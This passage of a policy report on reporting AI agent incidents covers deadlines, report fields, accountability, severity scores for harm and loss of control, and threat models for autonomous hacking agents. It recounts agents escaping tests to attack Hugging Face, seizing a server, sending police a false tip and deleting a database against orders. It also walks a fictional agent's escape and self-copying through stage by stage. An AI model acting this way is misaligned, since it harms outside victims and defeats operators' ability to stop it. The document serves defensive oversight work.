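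A control incident without an outside victim can also go unreported. When OpenAI's agents took over the package server on 26 June, no other company had been harmed. The cyber rules would have treated the event, if at all, as an intrusion at OpenAI, and the state AI laws apply to injuries or catastrophic risk. Reporting it could have warned everyone about what happened two weeks later.

Some operators fall outside the AI rules because they didn't build the model. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the test in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, but Anthropic had developed the model. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, so a hospital or bank that loses control of an agent built on another company's model has no duty to report under that law. The developer may never learn of the incident unless its customer tells it. NIST lists the division of responsibilities among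 developers, deployers and users as an area for future work, along with an update to its incident response handbook.

Nearly all of these deadlines have a weakness, which is that they start only when a company discovers an incident or believes one has occurred. Anthropic's model sent its false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by a few days at most. It would also have been stricter on a company that checks its logs every night than on one that checks once a quarter. Rules that set a reporting deadline therefore also need to require companies to check for incidents.

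### Healey's argument, applied to agents

Governments keep trying to harmonise these rules by comparing forms and deadlines, but Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that this will never succeed until they work out what they need the information for. A report should lead to an action or decision, and that decision should determine the deadline and the fields on the form. A government that can't name the decision has no basis for choosing between a deadline of six hours, which Healey says India demands, and one of 15 days.

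Applied to agents, the argument suggests that one incident needs several deadlines. The most urgent decision is whom to warn and whom to ask to stop the attack. Somebody has to make it within hours, which is too soon to confirm that the intruder is an agent, so a suspicion is enough. If the courier could tick "possibly an AI agent" on 2 March, an official could call the large AI companies that day and ask whether any of their tests had touched the courier's addresses.

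Such a call might have helped in July, when OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own tests until a week after it ended. Hugging Face had told law enforcement, so more reporting in general wouldn't have solved the problem. Solving it would have required an official whose job was to ask AI companies, and companies that could search their logs quickly for the answer.

Deciding whether the model should keep running takes longer, because it depends on transcripts that take days to read. It also depends on who has the power to decide. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, so it has good reason to want an explanation of the cause within days. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to pause a model. By Healey's reasoning, the state should either explain what the office will do with a report after 15 days or give the office a way to act on it.

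*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, setting out claims about why the model is safe enough. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that case. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment if necessary.

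Suppose the AI company in the example had claimed that its test agents couldn't reach the internet. The company would have to report the escape as soon as it discovered it, even if the courier was unharmed, because a claim the government had relied on was false. A company could avoid reporting by claiming very little, so an agency would have to reject vague cases. The proposal would also have to cover models in testing, since the escaped model was not yet on sale.

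Decisions about new rules and safety standards can wait for months, so quarterly batches of reports would probably be fast enough. These decisions require many comparable reports, including reports of near-misses.

Healey's principle has a limit here because the technology is too new for anyone to name every decision in advance. Hoefer expects a body of reports to show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. The reports could also help the government distinguish a new class of failure from one that ordinary security practice already handles. Officials might not know what to ask until they have seen the pattern, which is a fair reason to collect some information without a particular decision in mind. It does not justify demanding that information within 24 hours from people who are still trying to get an intruder out.

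### Whether more reporting is worth the burden

Healey quotes a federal government count that US agencies use 13 separate forms and 10 websites for incident reports. Only three of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements accept another agency's form. Miller cites a count of 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. A courier's security staff could reasonably object to another form for agent incidents, especially if they had to fill it in while the agent was still in their systems. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Adding a separate agent report soon afterwards would undo some of that work.

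The objection is persuasive against a new form for victims, but much less so against a new question on the existing one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2024) recommends a small core of questions for everyone, followed by others that depend on the type of incident. A victim who saw no sign of an agent would skip the questions about agents. Miller notes that electricity companies can already use a Department of Energy form to also meet a separate duty under the industry's own security standards.

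The institute also advises victims not to report from a network they believe is compromised, and wants outside investigators to be able to file the report instead. This matters even more when the intruder is an agent, which could read the report as soon as someone saved it and change its plans within minutes.

The burden is different for AI companies, which currently have few reporting duties. According to Johnson, many of their own researchers consider it possible that there were hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer. If a report took 30 minutes, as CISA estimates for its form, a thousand reports would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. That is little work for an industry that runs tens of thousands of agents in a single test. The investigation behind a report can take far more work, as METR's did, so it would be sensible to require a full account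 only for the worst cases and a few lines for the rest.

Narrow definitions reduce the reporting burden, but they can also exclude important information. In the first four years of one electricity standard, companies filed sixteen reports, and none described an event that met the standard's definition of a reportable incident. Perhaps nothing serious happened. The state laws on critical safety incidents could also produce no reports of qualifying incidents, and it would be a mistake to treat that as evidence that agents were under control.

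Companies probably worry more about legal liability than about paperwork. A candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer warns that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California has sued OpenAI over an attack that the state calls foreseeable, so a cautious lawyer would advise other labs to write down as little as possible about their near-misses.

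CISA has a programme for critical infrastructure information that lets it protect some voluntary submissions from disclosure. It isn't clear that an AI company's account of a test that went wrong would qualify. Congress could extend the protection to near-misses, where nobody outside the company has lost anything. Extending it to real break-ins would be harder to justify, because the courier might need those records to find out what the agent took.

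## What a report should record and who counts as the actor

The courier company in the March 2027 example needs to know what the escaped agent took, and the AI company needs to know why it attacked. A government that wants to compare cases needs both answers in the same format. Analysts can already fit much of this into existing schemes, but these work badly when the intruder is neither a person nor a tool that a person is using.

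### Where an agent fits in existing schemes

In VERIS, Verizon's scheme for counting incidents, analysts give each actor a variety, such as organised crime, and a motive. This works when a criminal launches an agent, because the criminal is the actor. For the courier's intruder, an analyst would have to choose External and then "Unknown" or "Other", so nobody could later search the data for agents. The analyst would also have to decide whether the agent intended anything before choosing a motive. VERIS has one code for unintentional acts and another, "Convenience", which fits an agent that takes a password because that is the quickest way to finish its task.

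STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for exchanging threat data between computers. A STIX file contains objects, such as a threat actor or a piece of malware, and links between them, such as "uses". The GTG-1002 espionage campaign is easy to record this way, as a threat actor that uses a tool, Claude Code. But version 2.1, which the standards body OASIS approved in 2021, defines threat actors as people, groups or organisations believed to have malicious intent. This definition excludes an agent that nobody directed. It should also exclude careless employees, but the standard's suggested actor types include "insider-accidental".

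Two features of STIX would help analysts describe AI agents. Its list of roles separates a "director", who sets the goals of an attack, from an "agent", who carries it out. This "agent" is normally a person, but the distinction also works for software. An analyst can also describe a computer system as an "identity" without calling it a threat actor. The main gap is the incident object, which in version 2.1 holds little more than a name and a description. Organisations can write extensions to record other details, but their data will be comparable only if they adopt the same extension.

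In December 2024, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues first posted *Position*, an early proposal for a form specifically for AI security incidents. They asked twelve industry experts what the form should contain and ended up with more than 25 questions. Many would suit an agent report, including questions about the model's version, its intended use, its actual use during the incident, and the security measures that failed to prevent the attack.

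However, the form treats the AI system as the target. Bieringer and colleagues exclude attacks carried out *with* AI as a separate matter, and they acknowledge that the form doesn't yet handle agents. They also record the attacker's malicious intent to confirm that a case qualifies, and the attack on Hugging Face had no attacker with such intent.

Later work has broadened the subject but has not produced a common record. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a response framework in autumn 2025. Hengesbaugh (2026) still recommends it in *Thought for the week* to companies that have not updated their plans. At NIST's May workshop, Nelson (2026) said in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that AI plays different roles in different events, such as the victim or a deceiver that serves an attacker or a defender. An agent that attacks on no one's behalf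 would need another role. In November, NIST still listed evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work.

### What the Software Engineering Institute found

AI systems themselves cause part of the difficulty. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied how people document AI incidents. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), it argues that a system's behaviour depends heavily on where it is deployed and with what data. Things can also go wrong at many points in a system's life, including during the response to an earlier incident, and outsiders can seldom work out the cause from what they observe. OpenAI's restart in July is an example of a response that went wrong.

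Turri looks to aviation and cybersecurity as models for AI incident reporting. Aviation reports cover the full timeline from loading to disembarkation, and staff can file them without being identified. Cybersecurity has standard vocabularies and a unique identifier for each publicly known software flaw. For AI, Turri suggests a mandatory federal repository of first-hand reports, an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, and a database of AI systems set up before any incident occurs.

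The database would save work, because a report could cite a model's entry instead of describing the model again. But unless it also covered models in testing, it would have missed most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those ran on an unreleased research model. Anonymity works much better for near-misses, where the lesson matters more than the name, than for break-ins, where the courier needs someone to contact.

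### The fields and the reason for each

A report should give the exact *model and version*, because a name like "Claude" covers models that behave differently. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 did. The report should also say whether the model was in testing or in use, and whether its safeguards were on. Public reports often omit even the model's name. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 cyberattacks since 2023 with stated or credibly suspected AI use, and gives a model name for only 119 of them.

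A report should record the *scaffold* in a separate field from the model because the scaffold can change what the model does, as OpenAI's experiments after the July attack suggested.

The *operator* is the party that can switch the agent off and holds its records. It isn't always the developer. For example, AISI was the operator when it ran its July test on Anthropic's model.

A report should include the exact text of the *instructions given*, along with any standing instructions and messages from other agents. "A user asked for a document" would accurately summarize Irregular's experiment but omit the standing order "Do not take no for an answer!"

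*Permissions* should cover both what the operator allowed and what the agent could technically reach. If a purchasing agent overspends on a card that works as intended, the company needs to lower the card's limit, but that won't help if an agent breaks into an account it was never given. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon Web Services' customers, advises organisations to catalogue their systems' keys, service accounts and delegated rights before an incident. A team that waits until afterwards may have to reconstruct rights that have since changed.

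Under *degree of human direction*, a report should record separately who chose the goal and who chose the steps. In 25 of the attacks listed by *AI Hacking Incidents*, the AI "ran on its own". The tracker covers attackers who used AI, so presumably a person started most of these attacks. The agents at Hugging Face also chose their own steps, but no person had picked the target. A single autonomy rating would not distinguish these two kinds of case.

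*Actions taken* should appear in order, with times, because a plain list of ATT&CK identifiers doesn't show how fast the attack moved or how its steps connect. Some actions, such as sending the police a false tip, have no suitable identifier and need a plain description.

Under *evidence kept*, the report should list what exists, who holds it and whether the agent could have altered it. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends that organisations write chain-of-custody instructions so that they can show who has handled each item. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Chain-of-custody instructions are especially important for transcripts, because the operator holds the transcripts and may be sued over their contents.

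*Confidence that an agent was involved* belongs in a separate field so that readers don't mistake a guess for a fact. *AI Hacking Incidents* offers a usable model with three grades. A case is "confirmed" (146 cases) if someone with direct evidence, such as the model's provider, states that AI was used. It is "strong" (110) if a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code, and "suspected" (33) if the evidence is thin. But these grades measure confidence that attackers used AI at all, and an analyst may be certain of that but unsure whether an agent was involved.

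The last two fields are *severity*, which is hard enough to need its own discussion, and *near-miss or incident*. The near-miss field needs separate answers for cybersecurity incidents and control incidents, since one event can be both.

### A complete record

The table applies these fields to the courier's case, with details invented where the earlier example had none. It adds two fields at the top, for the immediate actor and the accountable party. The courier files the report on 2 March, the day it discovers the intrusion, and the AI company adds its account on 25 March. Severity has two parts, harm and loss of control, each scored from 0 to 4.

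| Field | The courier's entry, 2 March | Entry after the AI company reports, 25 March |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate actor | Unknown, possibly an AI agent | One AI agent |
| Accountable party | Unknown | The AI company, as developer and operator |
| Model and version | Unknown | Unreleased model, build of 24 February, in testing, cyber safeguards off |
| Scaffold | Unknown | The company's own test scaffold, with a command line and no limit on run time |
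| Operator | Unknown | The company's evaluation team |
| Instructions given | Unknown | Find a hidden file on the practice network and attack nothing else (full text attached) |
| Permissions | A dispatcher's account, then administrator rights over route planning | Allowed: practice network only. Reachable: the internet, through a misconfigured gateway |
| Degree of human direction | Unknown | Goal of the test: a person. Decision to enter the courier's servers: nobody. Individual steps: the agent |
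| Actions taken | Logged in with a valid password (T1078), gained administrator rights, copied configuration files (T1005), changed nothing | The same, with times. Before that, left the practice network and found the password in public code |
| Evidence kept | Login records, network logs, a copy of the server's disk | Transcript, plus gateway logs that the agent could not alter |
| Confidence that an agent was involved | Low: replies within two seconds and a sensible reaction to an unexpected error | Confirmed: transcript and courier's logs match |
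| Severity | Harm 1, loss of control unknown | Harm 1, loss of control 3 |
| Near-miss or incident | Cybersecurity incident | Cybersecurity incident and control incident |

The courier can fill in its column quickly because it can answer "unknown", which is better than a mistaken "criminal". The courier learns from the second column that its password is in public code, where anyone else could find it, and can act on that.

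However, the courier can't check most of what the AI company wrote. If the company left a line out of the instructions, the entry "nobody" for who decided to enter the servers could be wrong. An outside investigator would need to compare that entry with the transcript and the gateway logs, so the evidence field matters even to people who won't see those records themselves.

### Whether naming the agent excuses people

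The entry "One AI agent" in the actor field is the most controversial part of this record. Critics can object that it lets the people who built or ran the agent off the hook. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People who read an incident report assume that the actor is the party responsible.
2. An AI agent can't take responsibility in any way that matters here, because nobody can fine it, sue it or dismiss it.
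3. A report that names an agent as the actor therefore places responsibility where nobody can enforce it.
4. AI companies write many of these reports and benefit when that happens.
5. Reports should therefore name only people and organisations as actors.

The second step is true at present. Retraining a model may fix a fault, but it doesn't compensate a victim. The fourth step is plausible because so much of the public record about July comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

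The first step is the weak one, because naming an agent as the actor does not necessarily keep people from holding its developer responsible. In its own account, OpenAI names its agents as the intruders at Hugging Face, and California sued the company anyway. But a state's lawyers read unusually carefully, and someone skimming a database might well look no further than the actor field.

A report form can have separate fields for the *immediate actor*, which is whatever took the action, and the *accountable party*, which is the person or organisation that has to investigate, explain and put things right. The form should not accept an AI system as the accountable party or let an operator leave that field blank. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, already lists the alleged developer and deployer of each system. Brennen similarly wants response policies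 to specify who is accountable for the response, separately from who takes part in it.

Barring agents from the actor field could itself put responsibility on the wrong person. When the maintenance agent guesses a password, the person most directly involved is the employee who deployed it. If the agency has to name a person, it will probably name that employee, even if a manager insisted on giving the agent such wide access.

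One difficulty with the two-field reply is that several parties may be accountable, as AISI and Anthropic may be for the UK test. The form should therefore accept several names, with a role for each, and leave the division of blame to courts and regulators. The separation also fails if people who publish the data drop one of the fields. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a live dashboard, has charts for the AI company, the agent, the technique and the means of entry, but none for the operator. An entry for the UK test could count against Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models took the actions, while AISI would not appear in any chart.

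### The insider, the accident and the flood

Security classification schemes already cover insiders and accidents, and these cases test both arguments. If a bank clerk sold the bank's customer list, VERIS would classify the clerk as an internal actor, but the bank would still have to explain to its customers why one clerk could download the whole list. Naming the immediate actor therefore doesn't settle who else is accountable. Banks do sometimes blame everything on a rogue employee, though, so the critics' worry is realistic even here. It is more serious for agents because an agent, unlike the clerk, can't be sent to prison.

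If a nurse emails a patient's records to the wrong address, VERIS would classify the nurse as an internal actor who made an error, with no motive. In this established usage, an actor need not be a culprit. Control Global's *Identifying control system cyber incidents requires expertise not readily available* quotes a US Government Accountability Office definition of a cyber incident that covers breaches of policy "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". The article adds that accidents are worth recording because hackers can use one as a template, knowing that it caused damage. A criminal could likewise copy a route that an escaped agent had found.

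Security analysts already accept an actor that can't bear responsibility, which is what the critics want to rule out. VERIS allows "Mother Nature" as the actor in a flood, and a company that put its servers in a riverside basement still has to answer for that decision.

The comparison also shows that the critics have a good case for making the accountability field compulsory, though not for keeping agents out of the actor field. Some floods may have no accountable party because nobody built the river, whereas somebody always built the agent and somebody set it running. An empty accountability field can therefore only mean that the investigators have not found them yet.

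### How inclusion rules change the counts

A tracker's totals depend on which incidents its editors include. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes cyberattacks in which attackers used AI. Hackmageddon includes incidents in which agents "escaped their sandbox, exceeded their mandate or acted without authorization". The AI Incident Database covers events in which an AI system played a part in harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment. Applied literally, these rules would give different results for the same events.

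| Event | *AI Hacking Incidents* | Hackmageddon | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's espionage | Yes | No, if "authorization" means the operator's | Yes |
| The attack on Hugging Face | No, if the attacker has to be a person | Yes | Yes |
| The false tip to Philadelphia police | No | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI's agents taking over its package server | No, if the attacker has to be a person | Yes | Doubtful |

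A single list can give very different totals for AI attacks since 2023, depending on how "AI attack" is defined. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 attacks. AI did attack work in 92 of them. It ran the attack on its own in 25 of those, and the tracker labels the rest semi-autonomous. Only 57 of the 289 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

The rule also affects the trend. The tracker's total roughly doubled, from 80 attacks in 2025 to 177 in 2026 up to 17 November, while attacks in which AI did some of the work rose about sixfold, from 13 to 79. Both counts come from published reports, so some of the growth may reflect greater interest in the subject. The tracker's editors warn that the counts show "what got noticed and written up".

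A reporting form that requires an attacker could leave out many AI incidents. Brennen describes a 2021 study of 169 publicly reported AI incidents dating back to 1988, of which 95% involved no attacker. A database of deliberate attacks would have kept about eight of them. Most of the 169 incidents had nothing to do with hacking by agents, so the percentage is weak evidence about today's cases.

What counts as harm also depends on what an organisation values, as IANS Research's *Tailor Your Definition of ‘Incident’ to Your Organization* (2023) explains. Verizon counts a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while some financial bodies look for actual or potential disruption to business services. The agent that copied the courier's files caused a breach by Verizon's definition, since the data reached someone unauthorised. The copying might not count under a rule about disruption,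 because deliveries went out as usual.

It is also unclear what should count as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face was one operation by hundreds of agents, and most people would call AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions one incident. Gibson (2026), in *More rogue AI attacks reported*, describes OpenAI agents that "infiltrated" websites of the US Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. This could be one event or three. A list limited to successful break-ins might not include it at all, because Cable and colleagues found only failed attacks, and their study probably covers some of the same activity.

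Hackmageddon publishes its counting rules, which many trackers don't. Readers can therefore see that an event involving two companies counts once for each, so adding the company totals can overstate the number of events.

People can apply even clear rules differently. When three members of Bieringer and colleagues' team used a draft of their proposal to label existing incidents, they mostly agreed, but they differed over the type of harm and whether an incident could recur in other systems. *Comparative Analysis of Incident Reporting Frameworks Against MITRE ATT&CK* looks for similar ambiguity by sorting the same known hacking events under three public schemes, including Verizon's. An agent form needs this kind of trial before anyone publishes totals from it. The fields for human direction and near-misses seem most likely to cause disagreement.

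### Scoring severity

Until the US agencies produce a common severity score, each organisation has to set its own. NIST, NSA and CISA note that some practices in their October guidance may apply only to incidents above a certain severity, which gives a company a reason to score its own incidents low.

A scale of harm is the obvious starting point. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. A language model rates every case in the AI Incident Database on all 13 types. The model agrees with expert consensus about as often as two experts agree with each other, so some disagreement about severity is unavoidable whoever does the rating.

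Harm scales work poorly for control incidents. Cases with no reported harm count as Negligible, so the June takeover of OpenAI's package server would have scored at or near the bottom, although it was a warning of what followed. Scoring two of the October guidance's severity factors separately, the uninstructed actions and their impact on systems, would work better.

The harm score could run from 0 for none to 4 for catastrophic. The loss-of-control score could be 0 if the agent stayed within its limits, 1 if it broke an implicit limit, 2 if it broke an explicit one, 3 if it got past a technical control, and 4 if it continued after the operator tried to stop it. These levels are illustrative, but an auditor could check the facts they depend on.

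The scores for harm and loss of control should stay separate. The coding agent that deleted a live database against explicit orders might get 2 for harm and 2 for loss of control, while the takeover of the package server might get 1 and 3. Both add up to 4, but the first company mainly needs to restore its data from backups and the second needs to stop its test. Multiplying the scores would be worse, because any escape that did no harm would score zero.

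A near-miss could get the same two scores, based on what would foreseeably have happened and marked as potential. These scores would be less reliable, because people can imagine almost any outcome. A company could still use them to rank an unused route to the internet above an order for too much paper that an agent nearly placed.

A score is useful only if somebody acts on it. Conard (2024), in *Quantifying the Severity of a Cybersecurity Incident for Incident Reporting*, shares Healey's concern that governments often collect incident data without making clear how they will use it. For agents, the most useful rule would be to stop the test at a loss-of-control score of 3 until someone has found out why the agent behaved as it did. The behaviour behind OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have scored 3 and stopped the test, provided the people on duty recognised that agents with a message board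 had bypassed a control.

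## How security and AI safety researchers can share threat models of loss of control

A threat model describes what could go wrong with a system, how it would happen and what might stop it. People need one to prepare for what AI agents might do next, because incident reports only record what agents have already done. Security teams and AI safety researchers both build threat models, but they start from different places, and neither group's models fully cover an escaped agent.

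### Two meanings of "threat model"

A security team usually starts by asking what an adversary wants, what access they already have and how skilled they are, then works out which routes they would probably take. It often measures skill by resources. RAND, a US research institute, sorts hacking operations into five levels, from an amateur who spends several days and up to $1,000 to a leading state that can commit 1,000 people and $1 billion. A bakery that expects amateurs can reasonably skip precautions that a weapons laboratory needs.

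AI safety researchers usually start with the model. They ask what it can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do when no one directs it to (its propensities), and whether people could notice and stop it (control). These questions apply even when there is no attacker.

Suppose both groups had examined the maintenance agent before it guessed a password. The security team would have listed people who might want the database, and would probably have treated the agent as something to protect from hijackers. It could easily have missed that the agent might break in just to finish an update, since nobody would gain from it. The safety researchers would have tested how often the agent guesses passwords when it is stuck, but they could easily have missed that the password was weak enough for any intruder to guess, or that a criminal might deliberately get the agent to guess passwords.

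OpenAI's July test had gaps of both kinds. The company was measuring how well its agents could hack, not whether they would stay within the task, which was what mattered to Hugging Face. Security reviewers who assumed a skilled intruder was already inside the test environment would probably have objected to the shared package server.

A human attacker's skill corresponds to a model's capabilities, and access means much the same in security and AI safety, but intent is harder to translate. An analyst who knows that a thief wants money can predict that the thief will look for the payment system. A model's propensity is a rate observed under particular conditions, such as how often Mythos 5 strayed outside AISI's tests, and it is little help in predicting what the model will go after next. It does suggest which conditions to avoid. Impossible tasks may be one, given how many of them OpenAI's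 agents discussed with each other.

Security has no close equivalent to the question of whether people can stop the agent, because defenders don't normally have a way to switch an attacker off. A security team that adds this question to its usual list will have much of what it needs to model an escaped agent.

### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

In March 2026, a group of AI policy researchers set out a concept that draws on both fields, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). A HACCA can plan and run a hacking campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. To qualify, an agent must reach at least RAND's middle level, which is the level of serious criminal gangs and is equivalent to about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million.

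Besides breaking into systems, a HACCA has to set up the computers it runs on, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection and shutdown, and improve its methods as defenders adapt. Ordinary threat models rarely cover these tasks in detail because analysts assume that human attackers can manage things like paying for servers.

The researchers treat a HACCA as a tool while somebody directs it, and as a new kind of threat actor once its operators can no longer direct, change or stop it. They describe three ways operators can lose control. The agent may pursue something other than its operator's goal, an adversary may sabotage it or take it over, or many agents may interact in ways nobody foresaw.

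Unlike the US agencies' October definition, the HACCA researchers' account of loss of control includes sabotage by an adversary. If an attacker sabotages an agent and then can't stop it either, people have lost control of it, whatever the cause. Their account is better for deciding how urgent an incident is, but the October definition is better for finding its cause.

Their forecast of when HACCAs might arrive already looks too late. Their rough threshold was AI succeeding half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person a month of working hours (about 192). In December 2025, AI could handle software tasks of about six and a half hours, and that length was doubling every seven months, which pointed to late 2028. For hacking tasks, the length had reached 80 minutes and was doubling every eight months, which pointed to spring 2030. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could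 handle software tasks of up to 27 hours and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At that rate, reaching 192 hours would take about 2.8 doublings, or ten months, which would be autumn 2027.

This calculation is crude because METR's newer tasks differ from the older ones, and because succeeding half the time may not be enough in a campaign where one mistake exposes the intruder. In the older data, requiring success 80% of the time cut the best model's limit from six and a half hours to 55 minutes. But an attacker who can easily retry doesn't need a reliable agent.

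The researchers expect states to use HACCAs first, mainly for spying and sabotage, and criminals to follow as costs fall. They also discuss two less likely but much worse outcomes. In one, an agent attacking a military network accidentally disrupts systems that control nuclear weapons, leaving governments little time to calm the situation. In the other, escaped agents sustain themselves indefinitely. The researchers think early HACCAs are unlikely to do this, because an agent would have to keep itself running and stick to its own objectives while several parties tried to shut it down.

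The July attacks are evidence for parts of this picture, since OpenAI's agents organised themselves and took over a computing cluster. But the agents still depended on OpenAI's machines, and nothing in the public record suggests that any of them could have kept running elsewhere.

The researchers make seven recommendations, mostly to governments:

- track what these agents can do and who has them
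- create shared ways to report anomalous agent behaviour
- fund defensive research that companies neglect
- help hospitals, utilities and other poorly funded services protect themselves
- tighten access to powerful models, computing power and financial services
- fund research on keeping such agents under control, including fail-safe shutdown
- set legal limits on using them, with senior officials approving high-risk operations

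The last two are the most interesting for a shared threat model because they treat governments as a possible source of the danger. Security agencies are used to thinking of themselves as defenders, but a state that builds a hacking agent is also an operator. It can lose control of the agent and may be unable to tell anyone.

### One escape in security terms

The researchers illustrate this with a story set in 2029. US intelligence agencies are testing a prototype that can hide in a network for months without contacting its operators. They give it access to its own weights so it can make backup copies inside the test environment. It passes the test, then finds a flaw in the software that isolates the environment and escapes into the wider classified network. An engineer notices strange logs many hours later. The agencies clean up and eventually relax. Months later, security companies start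 reporting a new group that attacks cloud providers.

The table puts the story in security terms, with techniques classified by ATT&CK tactic. The story leaves out how the agent reached the internet and what kept it running afterwards, so those rows are partly guesswork.

| Stage | Closest ATT&CK tactic | Evidence | Who holds it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passes its test and starts looking for a way out | Discovery for the search; none for the decision | Transcript | The operator | The operator, by ending the test |
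| It escapes from the test environment | Privilege Escalation | Logs from the machine hosting the test | The operator | The operator; the software's maker, by fixing the flaw |
| It spreads through the classified network | Lateral Movement | Unusual logins and connections | The network's security team | The same team, by disconnecting machines |
| A copy leaves the network | Exfiltration | Perhaps a very large transfer | The network's security team | The operator, if somebody notices in time |
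| The copy obtains computers and money | Resource Development | New accounts, payments, missing computing time | Cloud companies and banks | The same companies, by closing accounts |
| More copies run and stay in contact | Persistence; Command and Control | Traffic between copies; software that returns after removal | Cloud and network companies in several countries | The same companies and the police, if they act together |
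| The copies attack cloud providers | Initial Access and later tactics | Ordinary traces of a break-in | Victims and the security firms they hire | Each victim, on its own network |

Most of the scenario fits tactics that security teams already know, so they can contribute a lot without first agreeing about misalignment. They know how to spot a large transfer and which cloud companies respond to urgent calls at night. Describing the scenario as a series of tactics also makes safety researchers spell out steps that a phrase like "the AI escapes" leaves out. If each of the seven stages had an independent 80% chance of succeeding, the whole sequence would succeed only about 21% of the time. The stages aren't really independent, because an agent that is good at one is probably good at others. An operator may also run the same test thousands of times, which gives the sequence more chances to succeed.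 Still, going through the stages one by one helps people find which ones they disagree about.

ATT&CK has no entry for the agent's decision to look for a way out, although the operator could have ended everything at that point by stopping one test. It also has no way to record how much the situation changes when the copy leaves. An analyst would record Exfiltration and ask how valuable the stolen data was, but it matters more that the operator could stop the agent before the transfer and probably couldn't afterwards. A translated threat model therefore needs one more entry for each stage, to record whether anybody could still shut the agent down.

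By the last stage, the people with the most evidence no longer have the most power to act, and they don't know what their evidence shows. In the story, Western researchers assume the Chinese military is responsible until Chinese researchers report that the same group is attacking companies in China. The intelligence analysts recognise their own agent's methods but can't say so publicly. For about a week, Hugging Face made a similar mistake about who was responsible. In the story, the mistake could last much longer and involve two nuclear powers.

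### The agent as a malicious insider

People in both fields often compare a misbehaving agent to a malicious insider. The comparison is attractive because security teams already have programmes for employees who steal or sabotage. Like an employee, an agent has legitimate access, knows the organisation's systems and can do harm without breaking in. The usual protections carry over well, and they don't depend on knowing why somebody might misbehave. An employer can give each worker only the access their job requires, have a second person approve dangerous actions, and keep logs that the worker can't edit.

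The comparison with insider threats is much less useful for spotting trouble early. Insider programmes look for debts, grievances and sudden resignations, and an agent has none of these. An employer also can't deter an agent with the threat of prison. An investigator who relies on the comparison might look for a hidden loyalty to a rival company when the agent was only trying to score well on a test.

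Running many copies of one model is a bigger problem. The copies share their training, so if one breaks a rule in some situation, others may well do the same, whereas one dishonest clerk is weak evidence about the next because employees differ. This weakens the two-person rule. Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly approves a dangerous action 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it about once in 10,000 cases. If they are copies of a model with the same blind spot, the rate could stay close to once in 100. Dismissal also works differently than it does with a clerk, because the operator can start an identical agent a minute later, as OpenAI in effect did on 7 July.

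An agent is easier to investigate than an employee in one respect, because researchers can put it in the same situation many times and count how often it misbehaves. AISI did something like this with Mythos 5, and varied what it told the model. A developer can also retrain the model and repeat the experiment, although a model that recognises the experiment may behave better in it than in real use.

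The insider analogy also applies only to the operator. To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were outsiders with stolen credentials, and a victim in that position would waste time by interviewing its own staff first. An operator should use the controls from its insider programme without the psychological profiling, while a victim should treat the agent as an intruder.

### The NIST workshop and its report

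The two fields have started to meet in official settings. In its invitation to a May 2026 workshop, NIST described "a new class of incidents", and more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended. On 2 November, NIST announced the resulting report, IR 8621, which covers current practice, gaps in preparation and who is responsible for what. NIST's plans include new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents and an update to the handbook that security teams already use. Doing both is sensible because developers and security teams would otherwise each have only part of the guidance.

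However, NIST planned to divide the work along the same line that separates the two fields. Raunak and Cihon assigned attacks *on* AI to one workstream, and misuse and malfunction to another. When OpenAI's agents malfunctioned, they caused an ordinary cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face, so the people writing about malfunction would need the first group's expertise in break-ins.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA comes closer to joining security and AI safety, because a security team can look up a control it already knows and see what an agent changes about it.

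### Proposed channels for sharing warnings

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body through which companies such as banks or electricity suppliers warn each other about threats. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, that would pass information about AI security threats to critical infrastructure in the United States.

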